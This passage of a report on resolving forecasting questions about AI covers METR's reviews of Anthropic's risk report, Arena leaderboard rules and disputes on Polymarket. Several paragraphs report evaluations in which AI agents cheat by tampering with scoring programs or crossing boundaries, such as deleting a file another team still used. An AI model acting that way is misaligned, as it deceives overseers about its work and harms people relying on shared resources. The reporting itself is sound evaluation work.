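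METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

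A forecasting question on whether METR would agree with Anthropic's rating would have resolved as yes based on this review. Someone who saw only the outcome would miss the reviewers' doubts about whether Anthropic would notice if the rating became wrong.

The review was also less independent than an olympiad grader's work. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication, though it did neither. The internal version helped, because examples missing from the public one led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A resolver with only the public report would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

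In November, after getting much more access, METR published a review of another section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The forecasts "Anthropic will report crossing the threshold" and "a model will cross the threshold" could therefore have different correct resolutions on the same day.

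METR's greater access did not make its reasoning easier for others to check. Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with the review, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still state its conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A resolver can therefore quote METR's conclusions but can't tell whether another evaluator would have reached them.

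Outsiders can test some safety properties without the developer's cooperation. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

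Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8%, so a forecasting question about "Google's AI" would need to name the model.

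Gray Swan runs the same test on models from different companies, which makes its figures easier to compare than the companies' own risk ratings. But Gray Swan decides what counts as cheating, and other testers use different tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1% in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The gap between 14.1% and Astra's 0.8% could reflect progress between the two OpenAI models or stronger temptations to cheat in AISI's tests.

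Like Vectara, Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. It also revises its benchmarks, and one on a different kind of failure had already reached version 2.0 in the week of the launch. A forecaster using the tracker should name the benchmark version as well as the model.

### When only the developer has the data

Outside tests cannot fully replace company reports. Gray Swan tests models when companies release them, while Anthropic's risk report also covers unreleased models that only its own staff can use. Only OpenAI can search ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychosis. And few people would want an independent group to test whether a model can help novices make a weapon and then publish everything needed to repeat the experiment. Forecasters who avoided company reports would have to give up some of the most important questions about AI safety.

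A published rating is also easy to check. Anyone can open the document and see whether OpenAI wrote "medium" or "high" in well under the fifteen minutes or so that Metaculus allows for resolving a question. Metaculus' question on model autonomy, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, resolved yes, as did the one on cybersecurity. A question on whether models were "really" autonomous might have ended up like SneakySly's market, where traders were asking for definitions years after it opened.

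The rating can matter in its own right. Under OpenAI's original framework, a model that scored high or critical before safeguards was supposed to have safeguards before release. A government official planning for such a release has good reason to ask what rating OpenAI will give, even if she distrusts its tests. She can use the 30% figure, but it doesn't measure how likely a biological attack has become.

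Question writers can also refuse company figures that don't meet their conditions. Binksmith and colleagues did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed one. They also told readers that OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark in the survey, and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

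Similar conditions would have helped with the risk ratings. The survey could have named the original 2023 version of the framework, copied its definition of "high" into the criteria, and specified who would apply that definition if OpenAI stopped using it. The CBRN question would then have had a rule for the change in April 2025, but the persuasion question would still have needed someone to run the tests that OpenAI had stopped reporting.

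## Betting on the best AI model by leaderboard

Every month Polymarket runs a market on which company has the best AI model. It pays out according to a public leaderboard, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In January 2025, Mousterou (2025) noted that the market gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts trading in the December 2025 market at $36 million.

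The leaderboard started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks a winner.

### From votes to a score

Counting wins would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of one-on-one contests. Each AI model gets a score, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that voters will prefer one to the other:

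P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. On 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528. The 11-point gap means voters would choose Carbon over Argon about 51.6% of the time, a difference one person would need thousands of comparisons to notice.

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds to the score calculation the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. If two models are equally good but one wins more votes because it writes longer answers, style control attributes the extra wins to length instead of letting them raise that model's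 score, so the two models score about the same.

Length had by far the largest effect. If LMSYS standardised its measurements in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would beat it about 56% of the time. That win rate is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points, four times Carbon's lead over Argon. When LMSYS applied the adjustment in August 2024, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

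The adjusted ranking is also an imperfect measure of substance. LMSYS warned that length and quality can go together, such as when a model gets more answers right by writing out its reasoning. Style control may then take away credit the model deserves.

### How the rules changed

Style control was optional at first. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* suggests that it was the default for text by late August 2025, since it describes a new search leaderboard as an exception. However, Polymarket's main market resolved by the ranking with style control off, according to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* A trader who checked the top of the default text leaderboard could therefore be looking at the wrong ranking.

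From at least September 2025, Polymarket ran a second market with "Style Control On" in the title. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* records that Google won it in September. Google won it again in November, December and January, and won the main market in all four months. Most of the money stayed in the main market, which used the setting that leaderboard visitors didn't see by default. In December, the main market drew $36.3 million and the second drew $2.4 million.

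The way of choosing a winner changed in spring 2026. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Will any other model be the top AI model on April 24* use Arena's score column, while those in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* use its rank column. The table shows the rules for four of the company markets, taken from Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, its December page, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* and Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

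| Date checked | Style control | Winner | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Off | Highest score | Alphabetical order |
| 31 December 2025 | On | Highest score | Alphabetical order |
| 30 June 2026 | On | Highest rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| 31 December 2026 | Off | Highest rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |

Ranks and scores differ because Arena's traditional ranking allows for uncertainty. Each score has a confidence interval, a range of plausible values. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

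Switching from score to rank doesn't change which model wins if the score breaks ties. The model with the highest score always ranks first, since no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own, and the tiebreak then picks it over any other model ranked first.

Using unrounded scores can change the winner. Suppose Google has 1,500.4 points and Anthropic has 1,499.6, and the site shows both as 1,500. A resolver who applied the 2025 rules to the displayed scores would pay bets on Anthropic, because it comes first alphabetically. Under the 2026 rules, which use the unrounded scores, bets on Google win. xAI would have lost every such alphabetical tiebreak except one with Z.ai.

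Other changes closed smaller gaps in the rules. Polymarket's rules for *Best AI model on August 31* (2026) link directly to the page with style control off, and exclude models marked "AutoEval", presumably because software judged them instead of people. If the leaderboard disappears for good, the market resolves to "Other", whereas the earlier rules called for an unspecified "another resolution source".

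### When the settings disagree

Style control did not change which company led the main ranking in any of the four months above. It did affect first place in the results that LMSYS published on 28 August 2024 for hard prompts, a category of more demanding requests. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was alone in first place with style control off, but tied with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro when style control was on.

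Polymarket settles its markets on the overall ranking, where OpenAI came first under both settings that day. But if a market had used the hard-prompt ranking, the payout would have depended on both the setting and the treatment of ties:

| Treatment of a tie in rank | Style control off | Style control on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | OpenAI | Whichever of the three had the highest score |
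| Alphabetical order | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| A tie is enough | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Polymarket uses the last treatment in *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31* (2026). A company's contract pays even if the company only shares first place, so three companies could win on the same day.

A costlier disagreement may have occurred in August 2025. Mid-month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had taken first place on LMArena. On 31 August, Polymarket's market with style control off resolved to Google. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that one trader made about $100,000 after buying "no" on OpenAI at an average of 27 cents, so others were paying about 73 cents for "yes". Some of them may have expected GPT-5 to win and overlooked the style control setting. But two weeks of new votes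 could also have changed the ranking, and the dates are too far apart to tell which explanation is right.

Kalshi uses the same leaderboard, but its bettors pick a model instead of a company. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models on Kalshi's list came first, so every contract lost. Polymarket paid out bets on Anthropic in July and September and on Google in October. According to DeFi Rate, the two platforms' December markets also check the leaderboard two hours apart, so a model that took the lead at 11 a.m. could win on Polymarket and lose on Kalshi.

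### A market without a named leaderboard

Kalshi's rules were once much vaguer. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) gave an AI trading agent $200 to bet on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May. They excluded a market on the top AI model at the end of April because of its resolution rule. A contract on one version of Claude would pay if that model was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on 30 April, but the rule didn't specify who did the ranking.

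Gu and colleagues named several possible sources, including LMArena, Artificial Analysis and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They argued that the outcome depended on which source Kalshi chose, because the sources can rank models differently on the same day.

Gu and colleagues didn't report an actual disagreement on 30 April. Kalshi's Claude contract paid out, and Anthropic also won Polymarket's market that month, so traders who had assumed that Kalshi would use LMArena were probably right. People had traded $1.4 million on that assumption or a similar one. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for Kalshi's research group, contacted the exchange about contracts of this kind, and later versions of the contracts name LMArena.

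### A leaderboard that keeps changing

A leaderboard can change its methods even when a market names it as the source. In July 2025, LMArena began filtering out more repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes. It also gave more weight to comparisons involving models that appeared less often. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in rank. On 17 September, 13 days before that month's markets settled, LMArena began removing votes from people with unusual voting patterns. Any of these changes could have altered the order of two models with close scores, even if neither model had changed.

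This is source drift, as with the hallucination leaderboards, but Polymarket's rules handle it easily because the winner is whichever company the table ranks first at noon, however Arena calculated the ranking. Traders have to forecast Arena's methods as well as the models' performance, without having to argue about which version of the method counts.

### Testing many models and releasing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the leaderboard favours large companies. Its main claim is that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best. It counted as many as 27 models from Meta in a single month.

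Testing many versions of a model can raise a company's best score by luck alone. Suppose a company submits 20 equally good versions, and their early scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest early score will be about 19 points above that version's true strength, while a rival that submits only one version gets no such advantage.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy LMArena published in March 2024. It points out that new votes keep arriving after release, so any score boost from luck fades. It estimates that boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that a figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose variance the critics chose arbitrarily.

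New votes correct for luck, but a market can settle before enough of them arrive. Even an 11-point bonus is as large as Carbon's lead over Argon in November 2026. Both are Google models, so the bonus could have changed the winner on Kalshi but not on Polymarket. LMArena agreed to label some scores as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes, and added a "preliminary" tag in September 2025. Polymarket's rules for the following months made no exception for scores with that tag.

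The two sides also disagreed about a case in which identical copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is a good defence of the leaderboard as a rough guide to quality, but it is less reassuring to bettors, because Polymarket ignores the intervals when it breaks a tie by score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also argued that companies with more access to Arena data could tailor their models to its voters. LMArena objected that the reported 112% gain was on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and so was not evidence about human votes. But Meta had already shown that a company could tailor a model to Arena. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). LMArena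 then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies.

LMArena argues more broadly that a large gain has to come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best version. That is reasonable if "better" means that Arena's voters prefer the model. The Llama 4 entry was presumably better in that sense, but people who downloaded the public version got a different model.

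Arena, which decides these bets, also has a commercial interest in its relations with AI companies that it didn't have as a research project. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year. Nothing suggests that customers can buy a higher rank.

### Whose preferences count

A different group of voters can choose a different winner. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, runs a leaderboard that is also based on people's choices between two answers. It also uses a Bradley-Terry model and adjusts for length and formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second on 20 September 2025. Ten days later, both of Polymarket's markets resolved to Google. The models may have changed places in those ten days, but differences in the voters and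 their requests are at least as likely to explain the different winners.

Arena still has advantages as a way to settle a bet. Its voters write their own requests, so a developer can't train a model on a fixed list of answers, and neither Polymarket nor the companies choose the winner. Traders in the December 2026 market know which ranking will decide it, when it will be checked, which setting will be used, and what happens in a tie, so the result should leave almost no doubt about who gets paid.

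On 24 November, Polymarket gave Google a 97% chance of having the best model at the end of the month. Traders were nearly certain only that a Google model would rank first among Arena's voters, perhaps by a very small margin and partly because of longer answers. A manager choosing an AI system for her company's lawyers could easily mistake the 97% for a strong reason to buy Gemini. She would learn more from Arena's separate ranking for legal and government work, which doesn't affect the bet.

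## How often questions are disputed, and what reduces disputes

People remember the arguments over a fox's lipstick or an olympiad medal because the questions were hard to settle, so those examples can't show how common disputes are. Polymarket's records are better evidence because every formal objection there is public.

*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) analysed 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets from January 2023 to May 2026. Dispute records were available for 529,408 of them. People formally challenged the proposed outcome in only 1,634 of those markets (0.31%), but the disputed markets accounted for 8.6% of the money traded across the markets with records.

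Two other studies counted disputes per proposed outcome. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, or 1.0%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 proposals up to September 2026, or 0.2%. If the two datasets cover similar contracts, the number of proposals grew thirteenfold in nine months while the number of disputes grew less than threefold.

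That doesn't mean people got better at writing questions. About three-quarters of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's dataset date from 2026, when Polymarket was listing huge numbers of near-identical short markets, such as whether a cryptocurrency's price would rise over a given 15 minutes. Adding more of these markets would lower the overall dispute rate even if no other question became clearer.

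More than half of disputes seem to be about timing. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 votes by holders of UMA, the cryptocurrency whose owners settle Polymarket's disputes. Of these votes, 54% ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed one, such as "no" on 30 December for a question that runs until the 31st. Another 25% ended in yes, 19% in no and 2% in "unknown". Early proposals may explain why the 15-minute cryptocurrency markets had an above-average dispute rate of 0.40%, although their rules leave almost nothing to interpret.

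### What disputed markets have in common

The dispute rate varied with the source that Mahrous and Di Pietro could identify in a market's rules:

| Source that decides the outcome | Markets | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic price feed | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
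| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

The highest and lowest rates are the least certain, because the highest rests on 18 disputes and the lowest on about three. The rates in between come from larger numbers and show the same pattern. People rarely dispute a number that a source publishes directly, but disputes are more common when someone has to interpret a description or media coverage.

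These rates combine the effects of source and subject. To isolate the effect of wording, Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, quarter and type of source. They measured the reading difficulty of each market's rules in US school grades, using a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Each extra grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. The increases compound, so markets with rules four grades harder had about 2.3 times the odds (1.23⁴).

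Markets with at least one clause about edge cases, such as a postponement or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with markets that had none. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that market writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, which could explain the higher odds. Among markets with such clauses, those that covered more cases had lower odds of a dispute.

None of this shows that simpler wording would prevent disputes. A complicated event may lead to both long sentences and a dispute. Matching questions by topic removes only part of this problem, since a ceasefire and a by-election are both politics but may differ in how complicated they are.

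The researchers found a similar problem in their analysis of trading volume. Among related markets, vague phrases such as "credible reporting" seemed to attract enormous amounts of money because they were standard text in the main market of each group, which would have drawn the most traders anyway. When the researchers compared only markets with the same structure, the effect nearly vanished. An experiment that gave traders differently worded versions of the same question would be more convincing.

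### Whether anyone can see a dispute coming

Mahrous and Di Pietro also tried to predict disputes from the information available when a market opens. Given one disputed and one undisputed market, their model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time. If Polymarket's staff had reviewed the 5% of these markets that the model ranked riskiest, about 26,000 markets, they would have caught 27% of the disputes. Because disputes are so rare, more than 98% of the markets they reviewed would have had no dispute.

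Language models did worse at predicting disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) showed four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which were later disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly classified 57% of the events as disputed or undisputed, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o classified 40% correctly. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules isn't decisive.

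The two results aren't directly comparable, but Mahrous and Di Pietro's model seems better at predicting disputes. On a sample that was half disputed, a model with its ranking ability would typically classify about 70% of questions correctly. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of markets and could use the topic, source type and planned duration, while the language models had twelve examples and the text of the rules. This suggests that much of the foreseeable risk of a dispute comes from what a question is about and who reports the answer. Neither method could reliably identify individual disputes.

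Language models were much more successful once a dispute had begun. Wen and colleagues gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputes using only information from before UMA's vote. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the vote 90% of the time, and the weakest model agreed 71% of the time.

A model's answer can match UMA's and still be wrong. In March 2025, UMA's voters accepted that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, in a market with about $7 million traded. Liu and colleagues say no qualifying agreement existed at the time, but a model that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct.

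### How often questions are annulled

Metaculus and Manifold have no formal dispute procedure, so the closest comparison is how many of their questions end without a proper answer.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models take ideas from news articles and company forecasts, research them online and draft 14,073 questions with resolution criteria. Other AI agents rated each draft on its quality, its ambiguity and whether a program could resolve it. The researchers kept only drafts with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

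A human forecaster later resolved 100 of these questions by hand and found that three needed to be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% for the whole set, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8%, which is just inside that interval. The machine-written questions also closed within about three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open for years, giving their sources more time to disappear. The study is therefore weak evidence that machines write clearer questions than people do, though it is good evidence that they can write usable ones.

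All three failures came from missing data. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one statistic, and the other two questions named sources that didn't publish the required figures.

Bosse and colleagues also had AI agents resolve the questions. The agents were wrong on four of the 100 that the forecaster checked, for an estimated error rate of 4.9%. Two of the errors were answers to questions they should have annulled. Across all 1,499 questions, they annulled five. The agents based on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the questions were clear or that the resolver did not check carefully.

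In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) looked at 87,457 Manifold markets about events outside the creator's own life. Creators or moderators had cancelled 4.6% of them and resolved 1.8% to a probability, and 2.8% were still unresolved months after closing. The cancellation rate was 5.0% for markets that people opened about themselves, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Those creators presumably knew what had happened, so many cancellations probably have little to do with missing evidence.

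| Platform or sample | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Mahrous and Di Pietro | Markets with a dispute | 0.31% |
| Polymarket, Nechepurenko | Disputes per proposal, to November 2025 | 1.0% |
| Polymarket, Jia and colleagues | Disputes per proposal, to September 2026 | 0.2% |
| Polymarket, Mahrous and Di Pietro | Markets with a split, void or other unusual settlement | 0.4% |
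| Manifold, Chen and colleagues | Cancelled markets | 4.6% |
| Machine-written, Bosse and colleagues | Questions needing annulment | 3.9% |
| Metaculus, Bosse and colleagues | Annulled questions | About 8% |

Metaculus staff can annul a question without taking money from anyone, and its members ask about harder subjects than a cryptocurrency's price over the next 15 minutes, so its high rate doesn't mean it is the worst-run platform.

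### What the counts leave out

A wrong resolution appears in Polymarket's dispute records only if someone objects. Objecting typically requires a $750 bond, and half of the markets Mahrous and Di Pietro studied had less than about $3,500 in lifetime trading. A trader who lost $20 to a mistake has little reason to risk $750, so errors in small markets may go unchallenged.

Clear rules can also measure the wrong thing without causing a formal dispute. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, whose rules relied on a federal agency's website. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. The rules were clear enough that an objection would probably have failed.

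These counts also leave out official clarifications. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them on 1,350 Polymarket questions, almost as many as there were disputes in the same period. Most came after Polymarket had registered the question with UMA and before anyone had proposed an outcome. A clarification may well prevent a dispute, but it can do so by giving the question a different meaning from the one some traders had in mind when they bought, so fewer disputes could mean more criteria drift.

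The counts also don't measure how confused traders were before a market resolved. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about forces entering Iran that resolved yes after many people had bet on no. They had misjudged how UMA would apply an ambiguous rule, and a standard statistical test classed them as unskilled.

Platforms may never list the vaguest questions. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, treats clean settlement as a condition for listing. In his scoring scheme, a question on whether the United States will "engage militarily" with Venezuela gets zero for how clearly evidence could settle it. If platforms reject most questions of that kind, their dispute rates mainly describe questions that are easier to settle.

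None of these samples isolates questions about AI behaviour. Cryptocurrency and finance make up 45% of Mahrous and Di Pietro's markets, sports 28% and esports 10%. AI is not one of the twelve topics in Bosse and colleagues' set. For a question such as whether chatbots have stopped hallucinating, the dispute rates for markets that depend on interpretation are a better starting point than 0.31%, though even those may be too low.

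### Fixing the source

Naming a benchmark version protects a question against source drift. If the criteria specify the test items, the grader and the scoring formula, later revisions to the benchmark can't change the outcome. When Vectara replaced its test articles in late 2025, a question that named the original set would at least have kept its meaning. The evidence that naming a version helps is indirect. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that, after adjusting for topic and quarter, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for those with an automatic feed.

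A question tied to one version of a benchmark may be left without an answer, because the benchmark's owner may stop testing models on that version after releasing a new one. Someone then has to pay to run the test, and they can't run it if the items are private, as Vectara's are. Old versions also become too easy, so a question that runs for several years may end up with a threshold that every model passes.

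A fallback source helps when the first source disappears. It could also have helped resolve the two questions in Bosse and colleagues' sample that named the wrong publisher, if another source had the figures, but it would not have helped with the statistic that nobody collected during the shutdown.

Two sources create a new problem if they disagree. Traders had bet more than $6 million on a market about Venezuela's 2024 presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and international observers alleged fraud, so official information and credible reporting supported different outcomes. A fallback clause should therefore rank its sources and specify when to switch, for example if the first has published nothing within 14 days of the deadline. This makes the rules longer, and a second benchmark may measure something slightly different from the first.

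### Naming a judge or a panel

Even a good source doesn't prevent every dispute. Under Kalshi's rules for the Super Bowl halftime show, dancing without singing or playing an instrument did not count as a performance. Cardi B mouthed the lyrics, but nobody could be sure whether she sang, which left unclear whether she had performed. The law firm Steptoe recommends that platforms test their rules against such edge cases before trading opens and limit their own discretion in settling markets.

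When a judge is named in advance, forecasters can study that one person's views, and both sides agree beforehand to accept the ruling. This matters most when a question has no single correct answer, because the ruling can still settle it. UMA, by contrast, takes tokens from voters on the losing side. That makes sense if they got a fact wrong, but Liu and colleagues point out that such penalties aren't well defined when the rules support more than one reading.

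The evidence consists of a few cases. Gwern's role in the bet on image models and Paul Christiano's in the olympiad market both led to results that the losing side accepted, but neither case was close in the end. Nobody seems to have compared dispute rates for similar questions with and without a named judge.

However, judges can lose interest or become unreachable, as Edwin Chen did when Alexander wanted a ruling on Imagen 3. A panel of three with named substitutes is safer but takes more work. Even with AI assistance, the forecaster who checked Bosse and colleagues' questions averaged 13 minutes per question and took up to 55 on the hardest.

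### A language model fixed at launch

In the a16z crypto article, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes using a language model as the judge. The question's author would choose an exact model version, write the prompt and record both on a blockchain before trading opens, so that traders could inspect them before deciding whether to take part. At the deadline, the model would read the permitted sources and give a verdict. It could not be bribed and would own no UMA tokens. Hall accepts that the model would make mistakes, but thinks traders could allow for predictable ones.

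Kota tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The actual figure was 83%, because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Debate lowered accuracy to 76%, as confident models led others to change correct answers. On the 47% of questions where the models were unanimous and most confident, they were right 98% of the time. A platform could use models to resolve those questions and send the rest to people.

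Questions about AI would often be among the rest. The combined system was right on 93% of sports questions but 58% of questions about companies and 6 of the 10 about science and technology. Newer models are probably more accurate, but they may still share errors when they all rely on the same misleading article.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Wen and colleagues ran each dispute through the models three times, Qwen Max gave the same answer every time in 96% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in only 64%. The criteria should therefore state how many times to run the model and how to combine the results.

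If a question stays open for years, the developer of the model chosen as judge may withdraw it before the deadline. A question that closes in 2028 therefore needs a model whose weights anyone can download and keep, though that model would be two years out of date by then. For questions about AI, the judge should also come from a developer whose products aren't involved. A model from OpenAI, for example, would be an awkward choice to judge whether OpenAI's chatbots still hallucinate.

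### Several narrow questions

An author can also replace a broad question with several narrow ones. "Will hallucinations be fixed?" might become one question about short factual answers, another about summaries and a third about invented citations. People can then agree on each outcome even if they disagree about what "fixed" means.

The narrow questions need to be relevant as well as clear. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this by how much the answer to a narrow question would reduce uncertainty about the broad one:

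Value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the broad outcome, and q is the probability that the narrow question resolves yes. A yes changes p to p₁, and a no changes it to p₀. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 when its probability is 50%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that hallucinations will be fixed by 2028. Learning whether chatbots had passed a difficult medical test would move her to 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Her uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.72, so the answer provides 0.28 bits of information. The answer to a question about the wording of a company's announcement might move her only to 55% or 45%, which provides 0.007 bits, about one-fortieth as much.

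Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to write narrow questions for 293 Polymarket markets. They estimated each question's value from how much the market's price moved around the time of the answer, and gave zero to questions that nobody could resolve. Even the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. Writing clear questions that matter is evidently hard, at least for the models of early 2026.

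Splitting a question requires writing more criteria and leaves fewer forecasters on each part. Someone who wanted to know about hallucinations in general would also have to decide how to weight the answers.

### Annulling what cannot be settled

Annulling a question means the resolver doesn't have to choose yes or no when the outcome fits neither. The alternatives can be harsher on traders. When Kalshi settled the Cardi B market at the last price, a trader who had paid 60 cents for yes got 26 cents, although Kalshi never ruled that the answer was no. One trader complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

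But annulment also discards good forecasts. Someone who spent weeks studying the question gets the same result as someone who guessed, and traders have tied up their money for nothing. If a platform mainly annuls questions with surprising outcomes, its accuracy record will leave out the events that were hardest to foresee. People who expect to lose also have a reason to argue that the question was ambiguous. Listing the grounds for annulment in the criteria limits such arguments, but the list can't cover outcomes nobody imagined.

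### Rewriting a vague question

"Will AI chatbots stop hallucinating by the end of 2027?" needs most of these remedies. A better headline would be "Will ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini pass a test of short factual questions, with at most 3% of answers false, by the end of 2027?" The criteria could read as follows:

- The question resolves yes if at least one of the three chatbots answers 90% or more of the test questions and no more than 3% of the answers it gives are false.
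- The test is the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, as published on the day forecasting opens. The author attaches a copy.
- Each chatbot is the version that any adult in the United States can use on 1 December 2027 for $30 a month or less, with default settings and web search on. If a company has renamed its chatbot, the replacement counts.
- A named university group asks each question once, in a new conversation and without extra instructions, between 1 and 14 December.
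- Two named fact-checkers grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and a third decides where they disagree. An answer is false if its main claim is false, even if the chatbot hedges.
- If a chatbot copied an answer from a page that reproduces the test, the question counts as unanswered.
- If both fact-checkers find that a reference answer is wrong, they remove the question for all three chatbots.
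- If the first group can't run the test, a second named group does so by 31 January 2028. If neither does, the platform annuls the question.

A chatbot that answered 960 questions and got 24 wrong (2.5%) would pass, but one that answered only 850 would fail even with no errors, because it declined too many. If someone posted a prompt that made the passing chatbot hallucinate, the question would still resolve yes, whereas SneakySly's copied-prompt rule could have changed the resolution to no.

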